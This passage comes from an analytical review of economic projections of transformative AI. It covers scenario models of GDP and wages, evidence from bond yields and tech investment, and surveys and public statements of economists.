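| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
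| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario closely resembles Acemoglu's projection. AI does 4% of all work (4.6% in Acemoglu's projection) and makes it 26% cheaper (27% in his). TFP ends up 0.7% higher, reaching Acemoglu's gain for the decade about four years early. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply that AI does 30% of all work, the same share as in the extreme scenario, but they assume a somewhat smaller saving on each task (40% instead of 55%) and a ten-year horizon. Much of the disagreement between these economists is therefore about how soon AI will do a given share of the economy's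 work.

Only the extreme scenario is transformative by the research agenda's standard. TFP grows by 7.3% in the last year of that scenario, compared with 2.3% in the substantial scenario and 1% without AI. GDP rises much more than TFP because the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been, and this extra capital adds more to output than the productivity gain does.

The 15.4% figure is growth over the twelve months to January 2030, when AI is spreading fastest. Growth couldn't stay that high for long in this model, because AI never does physical work and would run out of cognitive tasks to take over. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Anthropic's public page on the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes the extreme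 case as likely driven by self-improving AI, but the model doesn't include self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues instead assume large savings per task, which self-improvement might produce, and faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030.

The labour share falls so far because, when AI takes over a task, all the wages for that task go to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper than the worker. In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of an economy that is about a third larger. That is almost the same amount as 60% of the economy without AI, so all of the extra income goes to capital. Workers in cognitive occupations lose 31% of their combined income, and workers in other occupations gain about as much. A transfer of around 9% of GDP would make up the loss.

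Some of these results depend heavily on how readily investors supply more capital, an assumption that has nothing to do with AI's abilities. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9.7% higher than they would have been without AI. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, they are 9.2% lower. If investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, they are 30% higher. The effect on GDP is large in every case, ranging from 21% to 43%, but the model can't be used to predict with any confidence whether the average worker would be better off.

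Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their co-author Peter McCrory told Axios that "it's not like an inexorable march" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful, but that interest matters less here than it would for a forecast, because readers can see and replace every assumption.

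They also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected from AI. The median respondent expected that by 2030 AI would match professionals at six of eight listed tasks and people would use it for 40% of what it can do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by a third, about half of its use to replace a worker, and a displaced worker to take eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Opinions varied widely. For example, 39% thought AI would make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40% thought it never would.

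Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, very close to the substantial scenario, and half of the results fell between 3% and 19%. The survey didn't ask Americans about GDP, so the 8.6% is calculated from their other answers and is not their own forecast. The calculation uses only the 3,259 people who answered every question. It takes the remaining assumptions, such as how many new tasks AI creates, from the substantial scenario, which probably makes the two results look closer than they are.

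### Whether the technology stands still

The projections differ most in how they treat AI's abilities over the period they cover.

| Projection | Date | Assumed AI capability | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu) | 2024, published 2025 | As in early studies, at the costs of the time | 10 years | At most 0.66% more TFP in total |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | As in early studies, but computing gets 22% cheaper each year | 10 years | 0.68 points more TFP growth a year |
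| Filippucci and colleagues | 2024 | As in existing studies, with wider adoption | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 points more TFP growth a year |
| *GATE* | March 2025 | Rises with investment in computing and algorithms | User's choice | Depends on the user's inputs |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | March 2026 | Machines improve as in past private business | To 2060 | Incomes 13% above trend |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | March 2026 | Machines improve as in the computer industry | To 2040 | Growth of nearly 10% a year |
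| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | AI can do 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks by 2030 | To 2030 | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher |

The economist Tom Cunningham has criticised some projections for modelling the spread of AI as if the technology were not also improving. The criticism applies most clearly to Acemoglu's projection. Its exposure figure is based on what language models could do in 2023, its savings come from experiments with systems of that period, and its share of tasks where AI is cost-effective reflects costs at the time. A projection for 2034 built on these inputs estimates the effect of firms gradually adopting the AI of 2023.

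Better AI would raise all three inputs at once. It could do more tasks, would be worth using for more of them, and would save more on each. If every input doubled, Acemoglu's 0.7% would grow eightfold to 5.6%. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Aghion and Bunel, because they allow for computing becoming cheaper, but their exposure and savings figures still come from early studies. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their own estimate omits AI's contribution to research.

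There is still a good case for the conservative method, which uses effects that researchers have measured. Anyone who dislikes an input can replace it, as Aghion and Bunel did. The growth models need guesses about machines that don't exist. Technical progress is also a poor guide to economic growth. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. US growth stayed at about 2% a year throughout. Someone who had predicted that improvement perfectly in 1970 would probably have overestimated its effect on output.

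Adoption is slow as well. Factories took about thirty years to benefit much from electricity because they first had to reorganise around it. According to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, most of them for only a few tasks.

These are strong reasons to expect that a large improvement in AI will have a smaller effect on output than its developers hope. They don't justify assuming no improvement at all. Holding capability fixed for ten years is itself a forecast, and it already looks wrong. Korinek and colleagues' estimates of AI use and savings in mid-2026 imply that AI had by then raised TFP by about 0.25–0.4%. That would be roughly half of Acemoglu's maximum for the decade in its first two and a half years. The figure comes from usage data and trials, and nobody has yet isolated such a gain in the productivity statistics. Still,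 Acemoglu's estimate is better read as a lower bound on what AI will do by 2034 than as the ceiling it was meant to be. (Acemoglu's support for the July 2026 call to prepare for much more powerful AI fits that reading.)

Output statistics may soon show whether the extreme scenario is under way. Korinek and colleagues' assumptions imply growth in 2027 of more than 6% in that scenario, about 3% in the substantial one and just over 2% in the modest one. The last two would be hard to tell apart from a single year's GDP figures, but the share of all work done by AI should help. By the end of 2027, that share would be about 2% in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one.

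## What interest rates and stock prices show

Investors act on their expectations about the future, even if they never publish them. For example, someone who buys a 30-year US government bond has to judge how useful the money will be in 30 years, and transformative AI would change how useful it is. A few financial economists have therefore tried to infer from market data whether investors expect transformative AI.

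### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

A person who expects a large pay rise next year has little reason to save this year and may want to borrow. If everybody expects to be much richer, there are too few lenders, so interest rates rise. People who expect to die soon also have no reason to save. The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is adjusted for inflation. Inflation-linked government bonds, called TIPS in the United States, show it fairly directly because their payments rise with prices.

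The standard formula is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption and σ measures how readily people shift consumption between years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set ρ at 1% and σ at 1, and note that economists' values for σ usually lie between 0.2 and 2.

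| Growth in consumption per person | Real rate if σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

A 1% yearly chance of human extinction raises ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about one percentage point. An extra point of growth has the same effect when σ is 1, so we can't tell from a high interest rate alone whether investors expect faster growth or fear extinction. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more when they might end up poor. When σ is 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in annual growth would lower it by two points.

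The 31% figure applies if everyone is certain of 30% growth. A chance of such growth raises long-term bond yields much less. Suppose a 30-year bond would normally yield 2% a year, so a promise of $100 costs $55 today. Investors then come to believe there is a 50% chance that, before the bond pays out, humanity will have died out or AI will have made everyone so rich that $100 is worthless to them. The bond now has only a 50% chance of being useful, so its price halves to $27.50 and its yield rises to 4.4%. Faster growth if AI does make everyone rich couldn't raise the yield further, because the $100 would already be worthless in that case.

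| Chance of extinction or extreme wealth before the bond pays out | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 28.4% | 10.1% |

### How high interest rates are

Chow and colleagues first made their argument in an online post in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They reasoned that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were radically underestimating it. By transformative AI they meant AI that causes either world economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction.

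Their academic version tests whether expected growth raises interest rates. Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship, but most estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead use inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries, and subtract an estimate of each government's default risk. They find that long-term real rates are higher when forecasters expect more growth, and that growth is higher afterwards. They also treat bursts of valuable patents as good news about growth, and conclude that this news causes rates to rise.

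This is useful evidence about ordinary growth, but applying it to a jump of 28 points relies on theory. The US series starts in 1999, so it contains barely two separate decades, and the main regressions leave out cases in which growth forecasts moved by more than half a point between surveys. Chow and colleagues also note that the prospect of growth gives people no reason to save less if they care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or if AI keeps inventing goods that make extra money as valuable as ever. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

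Interest rates have risen since the original post. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought that monetary policy probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing to build data centres had probably contributed. He concluded that investors do not confidently expect growth of 10% or 30% soon, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%.

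The level of interest rates is good evidence that investors don't think extinction or extreme wealth is nearly certain, but poor evidence against their giving it a one-in-five chance, because nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. By the arithmetic in the table above, a 30-year rate of 2.75% implies a 20% chance if the rate would otherwise be 2%, a 40% chance if it would otherwise be 1%, and zero if it would be 2.75% anyway. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) looks at a milder possibility and argues from the experience of the 1990s that real rates in August were lower than a sustained productivity boom would imply.

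### What the technology companies' spending implies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify this investment.

In their model, a company keeps adding data centres until the last one only just pays for itself, so if AI becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as much capital. They assume that the spending in 2022 merely replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. The companies' capital was then worth 155/0.25 = $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, and after replacements this is enough to expand the capital stock to

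(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7 times its original size.

Managers are therefore acting as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold. Nearly half the spending is an estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the five companies has issued formal guidance. Without that year, the same method gives a factor of about 2.0.

Wachter and Wachter say their calculation measures what managers believe, and that the managers may be wrong. The spending could be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, or a race in which each company builds for customers that only one of them can win. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it expects to be the only one to survive, they still get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

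A 2.7-fold rise would add only about 5% to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector starts at 3% of the economy. The paper's larger figures, 20% and 58%, require one or two more rises of the same size. Wachter and Wachter give each a 50% chance to represent maximum uncertainty, so the investment data don't support those figures the way they support the 5% figure.

They use share prices to infer a 4% yearly chance of a jump in the years after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of share prices in May 2026. If investors require a real return of 8%, with 2.7% from inflation-linked bonds and about 5% for the risk of holding shares, they must expect dividends to grow by roughly 7% a year. In the calculation, all of this growth comes from AI. If investors wanted only 3% for the risk, the implied yearly chance of a jump would be under 3%.

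Their results for interest rates weaken the argument that low rates rule out fast growth. Long-run growth averages about 7% a year in their model, yet the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point if risk aversion is 3, or about two points if it is 1. The rise is small because growth comes in rare jumps, and a bond's payment is worth little to people who have just become much richer, so bond prices mostly reflect the years without a jump. Faster growth would also make US government debt easier to repay, which could reduce the rise in observed yields by a further 0.2 to 0.4 points.

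### What happens when a new AI model comes out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study investors' beliefs by measuring how US bond yields move around releases of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger, yields should rise under the Ramsey rule. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

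To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random ones. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced changes this large about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time for a 30-day window. The pattern is clearer when they sort the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Yields fell around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and did not change significantly around the other 13. Random dates produced falls as large as those around the 17 releases under 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one.

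The result has held up with more data. Andrews and Farboodi's earlier NBER version, which covered releases in 2023–24, also found that yields fell. More than half of the dates in the newer version are from 2025, and yields fell around that year's good-news releases too. But releases came so quickly in 2025 that the average trading day fell within almost four of the longer windows, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one release from that of another, or from other news.

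In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely, either extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. The average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that chance would have fallen by 2.9 points. For the chance to fall that far, investors would have had to start in late 2022 by putting it at 2.9% a year or more, or nearly 60% over 30 years, which is hard to believe. Real interest rates should also have dropped by almost three points, but they were higher in March 2026 than in late 2022. Either the effect of each release faded or something else more than offset it.

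Andrews and Farboodi can partly test the extinction explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the price of one relative to the other. That relative price did change for bonds with maturities of about nine years or longer, so a lower risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

Other explanations are compatible with optimism about growth. AI might enrich the already wealthy, who save much of what they gain and so push interest rates down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, whose argument appears in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. The price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against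 their explanation. None of the explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news, since forecasts of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly around them too.

The study is decent evidence that AI news affects how investors value safe income decades from now. It doesn't show which belief changed, and because it measures only changes, it can't show how likely investors think transformative AI is.

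### Who will own the gains

The Ramsey rule treats the country as one person who receives all the income. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI has good reason to save more, even if average income is about to triple. If enough bond buyers are in that position, interest rates can fall while expected growth rises.

Two models by Caleb Maresca of New York University give opposite results for interest rates, though both assume that people expect transformative AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete for wealth before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. In the later model, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Because rates can move either way, Chow and colleagues'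 method needs an assumption about who will own the gains, which can't be inferred from interest rates.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) finds that bond yields fall around the release of closed models, which a company keeps to itself, and rise around the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. This hints that ownership matters, possibly because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation directly.

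Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth should raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing. Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that investors may also buy AI shares as insurance. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper.

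In Chen's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total output by 50% but halves ordinary investors' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by only a fifth. An extra dollar is worth about three times as much to investors after that loss, so they will pay a lot for shares that do well then. Shares in AI start-ups and founders' stakes would be better insurance, but the public can't buy them. The table shows share prices as multiples of annual dividends.

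| Yearly chance of the leap | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk narrows the gap because insurance has no value to investors if they die. Chen also argues that investors who can't insure themselves might want to block AI even when it would benefit society overall, but according to the preface, the formal proposition is correct only if extinction risk is removed from it.

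The model shows that fear of AI could make AI shares expensive, but Chen chose the inputs rather than estimating them from investors' behaviour, so it doesn't show that fear is why they are expensive. The model's multiples are also far below the actual multiple for the S&P 500, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 94, so the model is at best a guide to the gap between AI shares and others. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved unusually during most of the period around model releases. An investor who expects AI companies to make enormous profits and one who is afraid of losing a job to AI can both want the same shares, so the share price can't be used to tell the two motives apart.

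## Surveys of economists and their public statements

Asking people what they believe is simpler than working it out from bond prices, which requires a theory of who buys bonds and why. In 2025 and 2026, several organisations asked economists what they expected from AI. Most of them asked short questions whose key words, such as "substantial", meant different things to different people, but one survey collected numerical answers.

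### A survey that asked for numbers

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, had 69 economists forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. For comparison, they also surveyed 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Experts earned $100 an hour for it. (The fifteen authors include Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, who have themselves published on growth and interest rates under transformative AI.)

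Karger and colleagues looked for economists who had written papers on AI, growth and technology, spoken at conferences, worked in leading departments, or appeared on lists of well-known names such as Nobel laureates. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 24 work on AI, 43 work on growth and technology, and only two came from the well-known group. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited, who included non-economists, finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger, more European and less published than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to under-represented experience levels and continents, which changed the results little.

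This kind of weighting can't correct for differences in economists' interest in AI. An economist who will spend eight hours forecasting its effects has probably thought about it more than most colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's public summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the 69 as "leading economists", which is generous, since only 37% of them had ever published in a top-five journal.

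Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks, and cuts years of research to months or days.

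In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use AI, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%, so they put at least moderate progress at 61%. The table compares the groups, with company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts". Growth is the median forecast of annual GDP growth, averaged over five years.

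| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Growth in 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth in 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth in 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth in 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
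| Typical 80% range for the row above | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

The overall forecast of 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% average for 2021–25, but it is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29, most of which are close to 2%.

The ranges in the last row are very wide. At the top of the economists' range, the economy would double every ten years. For overall growth up to 2030, the typical economist's range was only 1% to 4%. Economists were therefore fairly confident about the economy they expected, but much less confident about an economy with extremely capable AI.

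They also forecast large changes in who works and who owns things.

| Economists' median forecasts | Recent value | 2050, overall | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | – | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
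| Annual TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 40% | 62% |

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation under rapid AI progress, or about ten million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest reflects an ageing population.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how spread out the economists' forecasts were and splitting that spread, the variance, into four parts. For growth up to 2030, the parts are:

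| | Within a scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among forecasters | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individuals' own uncertainty. The disagreement between individuals, shown in the bottom row, is almost all about what growth would be at a given level of AI, not about which level will arrive. For labour force participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement account for 39.7% and 0.2% of the variance.

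The survey's figures show why the last number is so small. A quarter of economists put the chance of rapid progress at 7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. The median economist expects rapid progress to raise growth up to 2030 by only about one percentage point, so an economist who says 20% should forecast about 0.13 points more growth than one who says 7%. The actual forecasts are much further apart, with a quarter at 2% or below and a quarter at 3% or above.

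One weakness of this method is that it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. The middle half of economists give the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. However, median growth is only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one, so moving across that range changes the growth forecast by only about a quarter of a point. Separating the scenarios would therefore probably not reverse the result.

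A more serious problem is that "economics" can include disagreements unrelated to AI. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, but two economists can also expect different growth because they disagree about immigration or trade wars. Even in the slow scenario, where AI matters least, the middle half of growth forecasts runs from 1.5% to 2.2%. In the rapid scenario it runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range more than twice as wide. Capable AI does make economists disagree more, but some of the 16.1% has little to do with AI. Respondents may also have pictured different things when they read the same scenario. Many of those who departed from the text imagined faster progress in AI's cognitive abilities and slower progress in robotics.

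The result also comes from economists who mostly expect modest effects. Someone who thought that rapid progress would bring 30% growth would care a great deal about whether it was coming. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked the same question about two other groups, US adults and staff at Anthropic. More than half of the staff thought that AI could do at least four-fifths of their present job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This finding is closer to Cunningham's view, although it concerns unemployment, and neither group is a sample of economists.

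### Whether a forecast of 3.5% growth takes AI seriously

In the rapid scenario, machines outperform people at most tasks by 2030. Economists expect growth of 3.5% two decades later, less than the 4.1% that the United States averaged in 1951–73. They may have forecast a normal economy with slightly better software instead of the one the scenario describes.

The most common reason the economists gave was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Many also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips and to the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

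Slow adoption explains the economists' growth forecast for 2030 well, since even with rapid progress the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours that year. It is a weaker explanation for 2050, because firms would by then have had twenty years to adopt machines that were already as cheap and reliable as people. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, growth should pick up over those years, but the economists' median forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%, while the AI experts' rises from 3.7% to 5.3%.

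Demography can't explain much of the difference either. A fall in participation from 62.6% to 55% over 25 years shrinks the workforce by about 0.5% a year. With a labour share of 55%, that takes about 0.3 percentage points off annual growth.

The strongest defence is that the rapid scenario covers only "most" tasks, so tasks that only people can do could still be bottlenecks. But the scenario also includes robots that can work in any home or factory, which would leave few such tasks. An economist who relies on bottlenecks has to name some that would last for twenty years.

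The economists' forecast for the labour share is harder to defend than their forecast for growth. They expect workers still to receive 45% of income in 2050, whereas in the wage models described earlier the labour share falls towards zero once machines can do everything. The forecast could be right if people kept the scarce tasks. But respondents may also have started from the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently, and adjusted too little, a possibility Karger and colleagues mention for the growth forecasts.

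However, a low growth forecast doesn't always mean that a respondent expects little progress in AI. Some respondents lowered their forecasts because rapid progress might lead to unrest, war or human extinction, or because people might stop working. Some of those with the highest forecasts wondered whether US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, or whether the United States would still exist.

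The typical economist gives a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7% in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid. The median TFP forecast for that period, 2.5%, is about two and a half times the recent rate, slightly less than the threefold increase that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal call transformative in their agenda. These economists seem to think very capable AI is a real possibility but is unlikely to cause explosive growth.

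Someone can hold that position after thinking hard about AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, written in September 2026, Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish and say that the explosion in capabilities predicted by technologists is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. That is above the survey's median but much closer to it than to the 15.4% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030.

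The survey closed in February 2026, before the AI advances of late 2026. Moll and Imas cite one of these advances, OpenAI's solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, as their evidence for a capabilities explosion. The 14% figure is therefore out of date as a measure of what economists now expect from AI. It may already have been rising, since a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability. But that panel's economic forecasts hardly differed, which suggests that better AI alone may not change economists' minds about growth.

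### Shorter polls

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls panels of prominent economists. The panels include more famous names than the forecasting survey, but panellists only agree or disagree with a statement and say how confident they are. In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, a poll apparently from 2023, 18 US panellists agreed that ten years of AI use would substantially raise income growth over the following two decades. Another 19 were uncertain, and one, William Nordhaus, disagreed. Only eight of the 38 expected AI to affect growth substantially more than the internet had.

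In late 2025, the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* asked whether AI would substantially raise income growth within ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the US panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, and the European panel's answers were almost the same. Agreement in the earlier poll was also 46% with the same weighting. Since the later statement set a much earlier deadline, the panel may have become slightly more optimistic.

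None of this shows how many panellists expect transformative AI, because "substantial" has no fixed size. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed with the 2025 statement, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. An increase of that size would be welcome but far from transformative.

*Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 poll, nearly two-thirds of the US panel were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment within ten years, and fewer than 10% thought it would. More than half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of many high-skilled workers. The unemployment rate can miss job losses because, as Erik Hurst and James Stock point out in comments published by the Clark Center, people whose skills become obsolete often stop looking for work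 and are then no longer counted as unemployed. The forecasting survey shows the same pattern, with a large fall in labor force participation but unemployment of only 6%.

The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026), a June survey of 16 economists, contains the clearest example of a question that people read differently. One of the 16, Bharat Chandar, reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that everyone expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs (Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers), eight expected no change and two expected a net gain.

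Chandar, one of the third of the panel who gave this answer, expects fewer people to work because they will be rich enough not to need a job, and did not mean the answer as a warning. The question had no time limit, so Chandar considered roughly the next 50 years. Chandar also held everything except AI constant and says the answer "isn't really a prediction". The forecasting survey avoided both problems by giving dates and asking respondents to take everything into account.

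Polls from autumn 2026 are no more precise about transformative AI. In October, 54% of 94 economists told the *Financial Times* that many or nearly all G20 economies would gain significantly from AI within a decade, according to 冷眸's Chinese-language commentary *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026). Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists polled at the end of November expected growth to continue and thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. Economists who forecast the next few years evidently pay close attention to AI, but partly as an investment boom that could end badly.

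### "We Must Act Now"

In April 2026, the *New York Times* reported that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but were starting to take seriously the possibility that it soon could. The Oman Observer reprinted the article as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. "We Must Act Now", a public statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, followed three months later.

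The statement is three short paragraphs long. It gives the warning quoted earlier, of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, and adds that this could happen much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. It then calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI and build institutions that will "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

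The more than 200 initial signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates, among them Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Axios reported two days later that the total was approaching 2,000, but by then the list included technology executives such as Eric Schmidt, so it is not a count of economists.

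Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, took the statement as an admission that the profession is "flying blind". Cunningham said much the same in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, writing, "We are driving in the fog". In that sense, the statement is consistent with the surveys, in which most economists are very unsure about what capable AI would do.

The statement's vagueness drew the most criticism. The economist Noah Smith explained why he refused to sign in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, published on Noahpinion. The statement recommends no policy, and Smith thought the organisers might later propose some, which the public would associate with everyone who had signed. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being told to act before they had any idea what they were doing.

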